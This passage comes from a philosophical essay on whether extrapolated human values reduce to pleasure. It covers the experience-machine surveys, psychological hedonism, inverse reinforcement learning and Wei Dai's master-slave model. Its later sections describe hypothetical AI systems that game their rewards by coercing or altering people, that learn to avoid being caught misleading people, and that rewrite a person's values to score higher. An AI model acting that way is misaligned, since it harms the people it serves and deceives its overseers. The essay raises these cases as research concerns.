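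Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, also considers how culture shapes the values people acquire. He uses a framework in which a reward function assigns a number to each outcome a person expects, such as 10 for chocolate and 0 for being in the kitchen. The function doesn't specify how the person divides the possibilities into outcomes. Aronowitz, in *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, argues that values influence this division too. Someone who asks herself "meat or dairy?" may plan a different dinner from someone who asks "spicy or non-spicy?" A tester who recorded only the reward for each dish could miss what mattered to each person about the choice.

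### Values as rules of thumb for feeling better

Milan Weibel's short post *Contra hard moral anti-realism* goes further than these accounts in reducing values to feelings. Like Müller, Weibel starts from what people feel directly, and assumes that people react similarly to most things. But people aren't clever enough to calculate what will make them feel best, so they do better with rules of thumb that reliably improve how they feel in the long run. They are more likely to pass on rules that sound admirable or help them get by. According to Weibel, people eventually treat these rules as mattering in themselves, and call them values.

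Weibel offers two explanations for why anyone would ultimately value something other than how somebody feels. Either a process without feelings "has at some point had write access to your values", or the thing they value is really a means to better feelings.

The first explanation covers too much, as evolutionary debunking arguments do, because natural selection, a process without feelings, also shaped people's concern for pleasure and pain. The second may explain how a value began without showing what it is for now. A girl might start telling the truth because her parents praise her for it, and as an adult refuse to tell an undetectable lie that would make everyone feel better. Weibel could say that her rule no longer serves its purpose in this case. By Sotala's definition, honesty is now one of her values, because it still appeals to her without the original reward. Her history is the same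 on either view, so the tester can't use it to choose between them. Weibel presents the post as a set of observations rather than a complete argument, and gives no further reason to treat her honesty as only a means.

### A sadist who rejects cruelty

Suppose a man gets intense pleasure from fantasies of humiliating people and wishes that he didn't. He never acts on the fantasies or tells anyone about them. A hedonic total favours them unless his shame is unpleasant enough to outweigh the pleasure. On Weibel's view, the rule against cruelty presumably exists to protect people's feelings, so the man has little reason to apply it where nobody else could be hurt. Yet he might still reject the fantasies even if he understood this.

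If rewards are evidence of what he values, so are both his pleasure and his shame. Suppose he starts out 50% confident that he values cruelty. He would have a 90% chance of feeling the pleasure if he does and a 30% chance if he doesn't, so feeling it raises his confidence to 75%. He would have a 20% chance of feeling the shame if he values cruelty and an 80% chance if he doesn't, so also feeling shame lowers his confidence to 43%.

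He may then explain away the pleasure as an inborn thrill at dominating rivals, which he would feel with a probability of 0.9 if he values cruelty and 0.8 if he doesn't. Combined with the original figures for shame, this gives a 22% probability that he values cruelty. He could instead explain away the shame as a fear of disapproval, which he would feel with a probability of 0.8 if he values cruelty and 0.9 if he doesn't. Combined with the original figures for pleasure, this gives 73%. If he explains away both, the probability returns to 50%.

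Byrnes's account makes it hard to trust the shame more than the pleasure. The man feels ashamed when he thinks of himself as cruel, and people tend to see themselves partly as others see them. In a gang that admired cruelty, he might be proud of it. If we went by what he says he values, cruelty wouldn't be one of his values in our society, but it might be in the gang. Millidge's account has a similar consequence, because the concept of cruelty and the reward attached to it both come partly from the man's culture.

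Sotala would probably say that the man has two conflicting values, since cruelty feels good to him and being a cruel person feels bad. Sotala admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their desires about their own desires. To resolve a conflict, he would have a machine predict how the person would reason about it until one side felt right. This is closer to extrapolated volition than to a calculation from rewards, because the answer depends on which reaction the man would endorse once he understood where both came from, and he might well endorse the shame.

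### Someone who can edit their own rewards

A commenter asked Wentworth and Lorell to imagine a person whose brain has lost all its reward signals. Nothing excites or disgusts this person any more, but they have a controller that can program in rewards, either roughly the old ones or new ones. The commenter thought that the person's life wouldn't become pointless, and that they would use their values to choose the rewards. If so, a person's values must be more than a pattern in their rewards.

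The reply was that the brain keeps stored estimates of what it values, which would last for a while after the rewards stopped. It compared the brain to a messaging company that keeps its users' messages in a database and copies them to a faster but less stable system. The company can restore a wiped database from the copies, but the database is normally the authority on what the messages were. Similarly, you could restore your rewards from your stored estimates, although your values normally depend on the rewards. A mind that had never had any rewards would have no reason to choose one setting over another.

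This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants their old rewards back, but it helps less if a person with working rewards wants to change them. Suppose a man programs himself to enjoy exercise. His enjoyment of a run is then no evidence that he values running, because he would have felt it either way. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush similarly, as interference with the signal, like half of a television screen turning blue. But they also say that a person's values have changed if something in the body, such as ageing or pregnancy, changes their rewards for a long time. Twenty years of programmed enjoyment would therefore count as both interference and a change in values.

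Byrnes doubts there is a neutral way to choose between them. Some drug users say the drug has hijacked their reward system, while others say they love it. He thinks this depends on whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. If so, a person who judges a reward unreliable would be expressing their motivations rather than testing them. Another commenter suggested that people learn early in life which changes to their values are legitimate, and so accept new sexual desires at puberty but not a heroin addiction. This fits how most people talk, but it adds a standard that doesn't come from the rewards.

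A machine that tried only to maximise a person's reward might use the controller on them without asking. Sotala would have the machine first check whether the person's present values approve of rewriting their brain, and would forbid the change if they don't, even if the new rewards would make the person much happier. Helping the man who wants to enjoy exercise would probably pass this test, but making someone ecstatic about everything might not.

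### What remains certain once a signal needs interpretation

The diner's disgust meets Müller's standard in one respect, because no better world model could show that she didn't feel it. But what she can infer about her values from the disgust depends on what else could have caused it, and she can be wrong about that. Her belief rose from 11% to 49% without any change in the feeling. When a reward isn't felt, as with the cocaine users who didn't notice what they wanted, even the evidence lacks Müller's kind of certainty.

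If the best explanation of thousands of a woman's rewards is that she cares about her brother, then her pleasures are evidence that she values him, and not just the pleasure of his company. Inferring values this way has the advantage of not treating her other values as mistakes merely because they aren't feelings.

The method may also fail to count avoiding pain as one of a person's values. People recoil from burns because of an inborn aversion, just as the diner recoils from larvae. If a burn would feel terrible whether or not someone valued avoiding it, then by the same calculation the feeling is no evidence that they do. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that a dislike of burns belongs in any short description of a person's rewards, but so does a dislike of insects in the mouth. The more natural reply is that people stand by their aversion to burns when they think about it, while the diner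 doesn't stand by her aversion to larvae. That seems right, but it means that which pleasures and pains count as evidence depends on what people endorse on reflection.

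## Comparing the result with what people choose and endorse

The last check on a set of extrapolated values is to ask the person whether they recognise the values as their own. Suppose a tester tells a nurse that she ultimately wants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and that her patients, her garden and her marriage matter to her only because of how they make people feel. If she agrees after thinking it over, the result passes this check. If she says something is missing, either she misunderstands herself or the tester has made a mistake. Her answer alone may not be reliable, since people like to describe themselves flatteringly. Philosophers have therefore looked for choices in which a person can have more pleasure only by giving up something else they seem to care about.

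### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick posed the best-known choice of this kind in 1974. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains and feel as if they were making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick asked whether they would plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse.

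Nozick's 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes several reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with preferring reality. Users forget that they have plugged in, so the knowledge can't spoil their pleasure. They can program in uncertainty, so life in the machine needn't be predictable. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. The alternative to plugging in is an ordinary life, since even someone who cared a great deal about reality might enter the machine to escape torture.

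People who still refuse seem to care about something besides how their lives feel from the inside. Philosophers have usually treated this as an argument against hedonism about value. But many people want things that aren't good in themselves, such as money, so the desire most people have for contact with reality doesn't prove that it is good in itself. According to the encyclopedia, it is better to argue more weakly that the best explanation for why so many people want contact with reality is that it is good for them.

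A tester doesn't need to settle this, only whether people would still refuse after extrapolation. That depends on why they refuse now.

### Why people refuse

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% of their participants preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

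Some people who refuse to use the experience machine are imagining a different machine from the one Nozick described. About a third (34%) of the students who refused in Weijers's survey gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might malfunction. Without them, about 44 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so 77% still chose reality. Distrust of the machine therefore doesn't explain the majority, unless many students felt it but gave another reason. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people accept the story as written. In a study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored part of the story or added to it, compared with 39% of other people. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* concludes that experts aren't immune to the biases that affect everyone else.

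One such bias is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene with the idea of asking people whether they would leave the machine if they were already in it. Felipe De Brigard asked a version of this question in a survey he published in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

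De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. When the real life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed. The life in Monaco was real and probably more pleasant than the students' own, so students who cared most about either pleasure or reality should have chosen it. Half turned it down, which suggests they were attached to the life they already had. With so few answers, the true figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Basil Smith (2011) objected that leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the students knew, so they may have wanted to keep their friends and family more than they wanted things to stay the same.

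Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard made the machine the status quo, which turned status quo bias in the machine's favour instead of removing it. Weijers tried to cancel out the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and students had to decide which would be best for Boris himself. About 55% chose the machine.

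In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) traces the rise from 16% to 55% to three changes. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised acceptance by about 16 points. Asking students to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added about 12 more. Dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12, and an earlier round of the survey found a similar increase from this last change, from 48% to 60%. On this evidence, status quo bias explains at least 12 points of the rise, and perhaps up to 24, because people are presumably less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

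Boris's machine is much more enjoyable than his real life, so someone could value reality and still think the extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 of them (90%) chose reality. Of the other eight, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

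Weijers later asked 140 people in the United States whether they would enter a machine themselves, and 42% accepted. He told another 101 people that their friends and family had all entered machines of their own, and that they would never see them again if they stayed outside but would meet enhanced simulations of them if they plugged in. Of this group, 68% accepted.

| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
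|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine; reality is a prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine; reality is a rich life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| For Boris, much happier in the machine | about 80 | 55% |
| For Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| For oneself, happier in the machine | 140 | 42% |
| For oneself, after friends and family have plugged in | 101 | 68% |

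The two surveys about Boris are the most useful to the tester. Acceptance fell from 55% to 10% when the machine no longer offered extra happiness, so people care a lot about pleasure. But a strict hedonist would have no preference between two equally happy lives, so we would expect a group of hedonists to divide about evenly. Rowland didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an option, but only one of the 73 people who chose reality gave that as their view. Rowland thinks many people see pleasure as the most important good for a person but not the only one.

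Choosing reality when no pleasure is lost doesn't show how much someone values it, because a person who would give up only a moment's pleasure for it would make the same choice. In the unequal version, about 45% chose reality for Boris even though he would give up a great deal of pleasure. These refusals remained after Weijers had done what he could to remove distrust and status quo bias. He had argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explained why people refuse. After the newer surveys, he concluded only that his fairer story gave no strong evidence either for or against hedonism and similar theories.

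De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and dislike of risk may explain the refusals. He adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users meet real people there, whereas Nozick's machine only simulates them, and the survey about friends and family suggests that this difference matters. If people stay outside mainly for the sake of particular people, they may care little about reality in the abstract, but they still care about something besides their own pleasure.

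Anyone extrapolating a person's values would also have to decide when to ask them. In an exploratory analysis of the 140 answers, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine. Weijers warns that he tested many possible influences without correcting for their number, so this may be due to chance. If it isn't, someone could answer differently when depressed even if they knew the same things.

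### Whether people already want only pleasure

A hedonist could say that even people who refuse the machine are seeking pleasure. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure forms all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modest version of this as plausible. People might avoid the tank because the thought of climbing in is unpleasant, just as they put off going to the dentist. But Silverstein's full explanation depends on psychological hedonism, and the refusals are evidence against psychological hedonism.

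Bishop Joseph Butler gave the classic argument against psychological hedonism in 1729. He observed that people want esteem, love and knowledge, none of which is a pleasure. Much of our pleasure also depends on first wanting something other than pleasure. Someone who doesn't care who wins a chess game gets little pleasure from winning it. If a player enjoys winning because she wanted to win, her desire to win can't simply be a desire for that enjoyment.

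The argument doesn't cover every pleasure, since a baby enjoys sugar without having wanted it beforehand. Hedonists can also distinguish between basic desires and desires for things a person expects to lead to something else. Perhaps the chess player first learned to want victories because they brought her praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that hedonists can tell a story like this about any desire, but that is no reason to believe the story. Someone could just as easily explain every desire as a way of surviving or of improving oneself.

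Some soldiers who throw themselves on grenades presumably expect nothing after death, so a hedonist can't explain all such cases by saying that the soldier expected a joyful afterlife. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, a dying woman fights to stay alive although she knows she has much pain and little or no pleasure ahead. A hedonist has to say that she secretly expects more pleasure than she admits.

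The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the question by experiment. In 1981, he and his colleagues had 44 women students watch another young woman, Elaine, who pretended to receive electric shocks. After two of the ten rounds, each student could offer to take Elaine's place. The researchers had told half the students that they could leave at this point if they didn't want to help, and the other half that they would have to keep watching. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which made her seem either very like the student or very different, because they expected students to feel more empathy for someone like themselves.

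If people help only to end their own distress, they should leave when leaving is easy. Most of the students who thought Elaine was unlike them left when they could. Only 18% offered to take her place, compared with 64% of those who had to keep watching. Among students who thought Elaine was like them, 91% offered when they could leave and 82% when they couldn't.

An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't stop a person from thinking about Elaine. A student who identified with her might have helped to avoid feeling guilty all evening, or to feel proud. The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. Experimenters can test these explanations separately. For example, someone who wants the pride of helping should be disappointed to hear that Elaine no longer needs help, while someone who cares about Elaine should be relieved.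 But an egoist can usually suggest another hidden reward. Batson's experiment was also small, with only 11 people in each of its four groups. It counts against one simple form of psychological hedonism, the view that people help to escape the sight of suffering, but doesn't refute every form.

Psychological hedonism is therefore poorly supported, although nobody has disproved it. This is a problem for *Volition*, but not for Müller.

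### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky would reject a purely hedonic extrapolation of his values. The futurist Greg Stock once told him that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery because they would be much more fun than research. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills might be possible, but said he would make sure never to take them. He would also refuse to enter a simulated world, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated.

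Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but an effect of an action needn't be the reason for it. Someone with a headache may take a painkiller mainly to finish what they are writing. To reduce all values to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only reason for every choice, and he thinks this would make it hard to explain how we care about other people for their own sake.

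Yudkowsky thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and someone takes joy in it. He sees no value in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room, where nobody can enjoy them. A hedonist will say this shows that only the joy matters. But the same method suggests that the discovery matters too, because Yudkowsky thinks something is also missing when a pill supplies the joy without the discovery.

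Yudkowsky later argued that human value is fragile as well as complicated, so that leaving out a single part could ruin the whole. A powerful mind that shared nearly all our values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might share our feelings but not care what they were about. It would feel as if it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing either. Yudkowsky would regard both futures as almost worthless, although each might contain an enormous surplus of pleasure over pain.

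Some readers rejected his judgement about the repeated experience, so the example doesn't prove that everyone's values have this structure. But it does make the test more important, because a mistake could deprive the person of more than a minor pleasure. If the tester wrongly treats friendship or discovery as only a means to pleasure, a machine acting on the result could replace it with anything that produced the feeling more easily.

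### Pleasure without happy lives

Today, anyone who wants to increase pleasure has to improve the lives of people or animals, because nothing else feels it. A future engineer might be able to produce pleasure without anything we would call a life. For instance, the engineer could simulate the moment a man hears his girlfriend accept his proposal, and repeat it forever. This would take much less computing than simulating the years they had spent together.

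Even simulated people with whole lives might have to live alone. Suppose that simulating a person takes 100 units of computing, plus 1 unit for each other person they know. A community of 100 people who all know one another needs 100 × (100 + 99) = 19,900 units. The same computing could support 199 people who never meet anyone. To maximise pleasure, the engineer should choose the solitary people unless company makes each person about twice as happy. These numbers are invented, but the real ones could lead to the same choice.

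A hedonist can reply that minds may need memories, plans and relationships to feel great pleasure, in which case the most pleasant future would contain rich lives. This may be true, but anyone who is relieved to hear it cares about more than pleasure. If they would object to the repeated proposal even in a world where it did produce the most pleasure, they value rich lives for more than the pleasure in them. The argument has no force for people who accept the repeated proposal.

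Many people prefer a life that improves, and in *The Experience Machine*, Nozick suggests that most of us would give up some happiness to have one. A single moment repeated on a loop can't improve. A meditator's report adds a small piece of evidence. He says he learned to produce intense pleasure whenever he likes, but after about ten minutes he gets bored and wants to do something less pleasant, even though the pleasure is as strong as before. A hedonist could answer that boredom is unpleasant, so the meditator's overall hedonic tone must have fallen, and that he may not have noticed how much the boredom took away from the pleasure.

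### Whether better information would remove the resistance

Rawlette, who thinks that goodness is a felt quality of experience, accepts that people resist the experience machine. Writing as Sharon Hewitt, she argued that we can't see where such quick judgements come from, so they don't reliably show what is valuable in itself. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she gives a similar answer to a case in which someone has kidnapped your spouse and left a perfect robot copy, while your real spouse lives elsewhere with a robot copy of you. Neither of you ever finds out, and you are both as happy as before. Rawlette says she might choose to keep her real spouse, but suspects that this is only a preference, since social creatures like us would naturally dislike the idea even if the exchange wasn't bad for anybody.

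She treats her own reaction to pleasure machines the same way. Filling the world with machines that feel pleasure all day seems repugnant to her at first, but she allows that some states of the world may be good even though humans can't like them.

This is a reasonable defence of hedonism about value, but it doesn't help a hedonic extrapolation pass its test. If people would prefer their real spouses even after learning everything relevant, that preference belongs in their extrapolated volition, whether or not what they prefer is good. For the extrapolation to pass, a hedonist has to claim that the preference would disappear.

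Hedonists expect a fully informed person to see that the preference for reality is a habit left by evolution and upbringing, useful because people who ignore reality usually come to harm. The surveys give this view some support, since acceptance of the experience machine rose each time Weijers removed a source of confusion. Critics reply that the view assumes the hedonist's conclusion. Nozick has already told the people who refuse that the machine works, that they will never find out they are in it, and that life inside will be wonderful. If they still refuse, the hedonist can say that they haven't understood that only feelings matter, but that is the claim in dispute.

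People who refuse the machine might not know how good it feels. Weijers's story asks readers to imagine having tried it, but imagining it isn't the same as trying it. If someone spends a month inside and then begs to go back, they may have learned how much they value bliss, or the machine may have given them a craving, like the patients who kept pressing the buttons on their own electrodes. Asking them while they are inside would be no better, because they would say they were happy with their friends without realizing that those friends weren't real.

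Critics can also beg the question if they assume that people would still refuse, after any amount of thought, whatever they refuse today. A fair tester would make only corrections that both sides accept, such as removing distrust of the machine and attachment to the status quo. After such corrections, nearly everyone has so far preferred reality when it meant no loss of happiness, and somewhat under half have preferred it when it meant a large loss. If a tester also corrects Phoebe's refusal to enter the machine because the tester believes only pleasure is good, the tester has used hedonism to decide what she would want.

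## Deciding whether human motivation can serve as a target

An engineer building a machine to act on people's values has to specify in advance what the machine should consult, whereas a human tester can go back to Phoebe, ask what she meant and start again. "Whatever people are motivated by" can refer to several things within one person, and they may call for different actions. Its appeal as a target is that it seems to avoid the dispute about hedonism, because the machine would study people instead of taking a side.

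### Three layers of motivation

Nadia has smoked for fifteen years and wants to quit. Her innate drives, meaning motivations whose basic triggers are genetic, are not specifically about cigarettes. Nicotine acts on a reward system that evolved long before people smoked, withdrawal is unpleasant, and Nadia wants the people around her to like her. A machine that served only these drives would look for the easiest way to satisfy them. It might give her nicotine without the smoke or a drug that prevented withdrawal, and it would have no reason to prefer either one.

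Her learned values are more specific. She cares about the cigarette with her morning coffee, the breaks with two colleagues who also smoke, her running, and her daughter's good opinion of her. A machine that served these values would try to protect all of them, perhaps by inventing a harmless cigarette.

When Nadia thinks it over, though, she wants to stop needing something fifteen times a day, not to have a harmless cigarette. She would accept three miserable months to get there. A machine that served what she endorses on reflection would help her quit and treat the craving as an obstacle.

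Her drives, her learned values and what she endorses on reflection could each count as what motivates her. The drives are the most stable and the most widely shared, but they leave out nearly everything she would say she cares about. Her learned values explain most of her behaviour, but they conflict. Reflective endorsement is closest to extrapolated volition, but it may change within a day, and on Byrnes's account it depends partly on how she wants to see herself. The engineer couldn't decide which of the three to serve by measuring her brain more precisely.

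### What behaviour cannot reveal

A machine could instead watch what Nadia does and work out which values explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual versions assume that people pursue their aims well, apart from random slips. On that assumption, the machine would conclude from Nadia's fifteen years of smoking that she values smoking. To avoid this conclusion, it has to infer her values together with how poorly she pursues them.

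Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observation alone can't separate a person's values from their reasoning and biases. They describe a person using a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy π gives the action the person takes in each situation. The reward function R represents the person's values by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

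For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is, which proves the claim. Further observation wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Some of these explanations are easy to write down. For example, in each of three situations from Nadia's week, R could assign 1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternative.

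| Situation | What Nadia does | R for smoking / not smoking | −R for smoking / not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| After coffee | Smokes | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| On a break with colleagues | Smokes | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| At home with her daughter | Doesn't smoke | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |

A perfectly rational agent with values R always picks the action with the higher number under R, so it behaves exactly as Nadia does. A perfectly anti-rational agent with values −R always picks the action with the lower number under −R, which is the same action. An agent with no values that follows three fixed habits also behaves this way. Nadia's friends would give a fourth explanation, that she values her health and her daughter but often gives in to the craving.

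A machine would have a reason to help her quit only if it accepted her friends' explanation. If her values are R, it should keep her supplied with cigarettes. If they are −R, it should prevent everything she now chooses to do, including keeping smoke away from her daughter. If she has no values, nothing it does can help or harm her.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If the shortest program for Nadia's policy takes a million bits, no explanation can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. The rational, anti-rational and habit explanations need only the policy and a few brief instructions, perhaps 1,000,100 bits. Her friends' explanation also has to specify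 which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, which might take another 50,000 bits. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so her friends' sensible explanation would start with almost no chance of being right.

The sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which Nadia wants to be ill and her daughter to suffer, but nearly always acts against her own aims. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner turns one explanation into the other, and this takes only a few bits.

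Armstrong and Mindermann proved their claims about the short explanations and the mirror image for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, and they cite evidence that human error is intricate. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to specify the size of every such bias. Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation still fails, because simplicity can't distinguish a loving mother from her mirror image.

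People judge one another's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine would need some too.

### Whether feelings supply the missing assumption

An obvious assumption for hedonists is that pleasure indicates what a person values and pain indicates what they want to avoid. Wentworth and Lorell already rely on a similar assumption, that people tend to find the things they value rewarding.

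This rules out the absurd explanations of Nadia's behaviour. If she is happy with her daughter and miserable when the girl is ill, her values aren't the reverse of what they seem, and she isn't just following habits. Nadia doesn't need the assumption for her own case, since someone with a bad toothache doesn't have to study their own behaviour to know whether they want the pain to stop.

A machine has no such access to Nadia's feelings, so it has to find them in her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how looking inside an agent can help. Alice has a full house, which beats everything Bob could hold except four tens. Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and think she has probably won, judging by the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think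 she has probably lost, judging by his confidence. Her call is consistent with both explanations, but the program she was running could distinguish them if we could read it. We might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 0.5, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 0.5.

Reading the program helps only if the names in it mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no such names. Someone has to decide which brain activity is pleasure, usually by checking it against what people say and do, and interpreting speech and behaviour requires further assumptions. These may be modest, such as the assumption that people who say something hurts usually dislike it, which nearly everyone would accept. But they are still assumptions, and no experiment could refute someone who insisted that pain is a sign of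 what is good for us.

Feelings are less helpful for deciding which of the sensible explanations is right. Nadia enjoys her first cigarette of the day, and quitting will hurt. Taken at face value, her feelings are equally good evidence that she values smoking and that she values running. To classify the craving as an error, the machine would have to assume that some pleasures count for less than others, and it can't learn which ones from Nadia's pleasures.

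### Whose values to extrapolate

In Wei Dai's master-slave model, pleasure and pain may not be evidence of a person's values. The model deliberately simplifies the mind into two parts. The master is unconscious and wants health, sex, status and power. The slave is conscious and chooses everything the person does. It wants pleasure and the absence of pain, among other things. The master can't act directly, so it controls the slave by handing out pleasure and pain and by changing what else the slave wants.

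For instance, the master might make the slave fascinated by number theory when mathematics offers a route to status. If the master finds a better route years later, the person suddenly feels that mathematics is a waste of time and that politics and charity are what matter, and experiences this as a change of heart. Dai's model would also explain why people who like pleasure refuse to have their brains stimulated into permanent bliss. Someone in that state has little chance of gaining status, so the master makes the slave averse to it. Similarly, an idealist can sincerely want power for the sake of others and lose interest in them after getting it.

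Nadia took up smoking at sixteen, when her friends smoked. Most of them have now quit, and she has begun to find the smell disgusting. If the model is right, her wish to quit may be only the latest change in what she wants.

Dai asks whose values we should extrapolate. If we treat the two parts as one agent, the master's aims look like the real ones and the slave's look like means to them, so the machine should pursue status and power for Nadia, which she would sincerely deny wanting. If we extrapolate only the slave, we favour the part that is conscious and makes the decisions, but the result depends on when we do it. A machine that consulted Nadia at sixteen would have protected her smoking. We could also seek a compromise between the two, but it's unclear why the slave should bargain with a master it would probably reject if it knew about it.

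The model gives some support to hedonism. Pleasure and the avoidance of pain are the slave's only aims that the master never rewrites, so they would be a stable target. But a machine that maximized the slave's pleasure would put the slave in a state of permanent bliss, which the slave now sincerely refuses. A hedonist would have to dismiss that refusal as the master's work, and would then have to dismiss the slave's concern for other people for the same reason.

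Dai intended the model as a test for methods of extrapolation, not as a theory of the brain. It leaves out weakness of will, which is a large part of Nadia's problem. It also gives the hidden part its own aims and plans, though a collection of innate drives might produce the same shifts without planning. In that case, the engineer wouldn't have to consider a second set of wishes. But the conscious part's aims would still change with its circumstances, so the result would still depend on the date.

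### Fitting motivation too closely or too loosely

An engineer could choose a target somewhere between the reward signal and a person's present wishes. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains why this is hard. He writes about future machines that learn somewhat like brains, but many of his examples come from people. In his account, one learning process improves the world model, while another keeps adjusting the learner's desires until they match its rewards.

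The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the rewards, including any mistakes in the rewards. If a machine is rewarded when people give it good feedback, it may come to want good feedback by any means, such as kidnapping those people's families. If the reward depends on signs of happiness, the machine may alter people to make them show more of those signs. Nadia's desires are under the same pressure, since nicotine activates a system that evolved to reward other things.

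If the process stops early, the result depends on when it stops. Suppose that at sixteen Nadia's desire for cigarettes was −5, that each cigarette gave her a reward of +5, and that each one closed a tenth of the remaining gap between desire and reward. After three cigarettes, her desire would have been about −2.3, and she would still have preferred not to smoke. After seven it would have been just above zero, and after thirty about 4.6. Her rewards give no reason to choose one of these points as the one that shows her values.

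People sometimes stop the process themselves. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He also imagines a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed. Both examples complicate extrapolation. Learning what smoking is like might add to the knowledge of someone who has never smoked, but the experience might also make them want cigarettes. A procedure that adds information therefore needs a way to identify which kinds would change the person instead of informing them.

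Early stopping would work well if a learner always picked up the intended aim before the errors, but Byrnes doubts that it does. He expects a machine that people scold for misleading them to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the scolding follows directly from being caught.

A machine with frozen desires also has to apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Byrnes thinks we underestimate this difficulty because of how we use phrases like "human flourishing". People judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing by imagining it and noticing how they react, and the phrase partly means "whatever seems good to me". A machine without those reactions has only the associations the phrase had when the machine's desires were frozen. A commenter replied that current language models already reason quite well about unusual cases, using moral intuitions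 picked up from text and training. Byrnes had already argued in a footnote that most cases we can think of aren't really new to such models, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

Byrnes suggests that the human brain solves part of the problem by updating some desires only in certain conditions. People learn compassion when others are physically present, and he thinks the brain stops adjusting it when they are alone. That would explain why most of us don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though we could often get away with it. The commenter points out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them, and argues that people learn much of their morality from culture and reasoning. This is a serious objection for anyone who expects morality to come mostly from innate compassion.

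A machine could also improve the fit by changing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine trying to satisfy someone's values may gain by replacing them, even if it thinks the replacements probably don't count. Suppose helping Nadia as she is scores 0.60 a day. The machine could instead make her want only something trivially easy. Suppose her new life would score 1 by her new values and 0.59 by her old ones. If the machine assigns a 5% probability to the new values being the ones that count, changing her has an expected score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.61, slightly better than helping her as she is. To prevent this, the target would have to include something like a right to one's own mind, which Armstrong and Mindermann say their mathematics doesn't yet capture.

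### Targets that do not start from pleasure

Some writers would base the target on biology without giving pleasure and pain a special place. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, in which the AI safety writer Roger Dearnaley defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include a liking for parks and honesty, and the compromises that allow people to live in groups. On this definition, an evolutionary origin is what makes something a human value, whereas in debunking arguments it is a reason to doubt the value.

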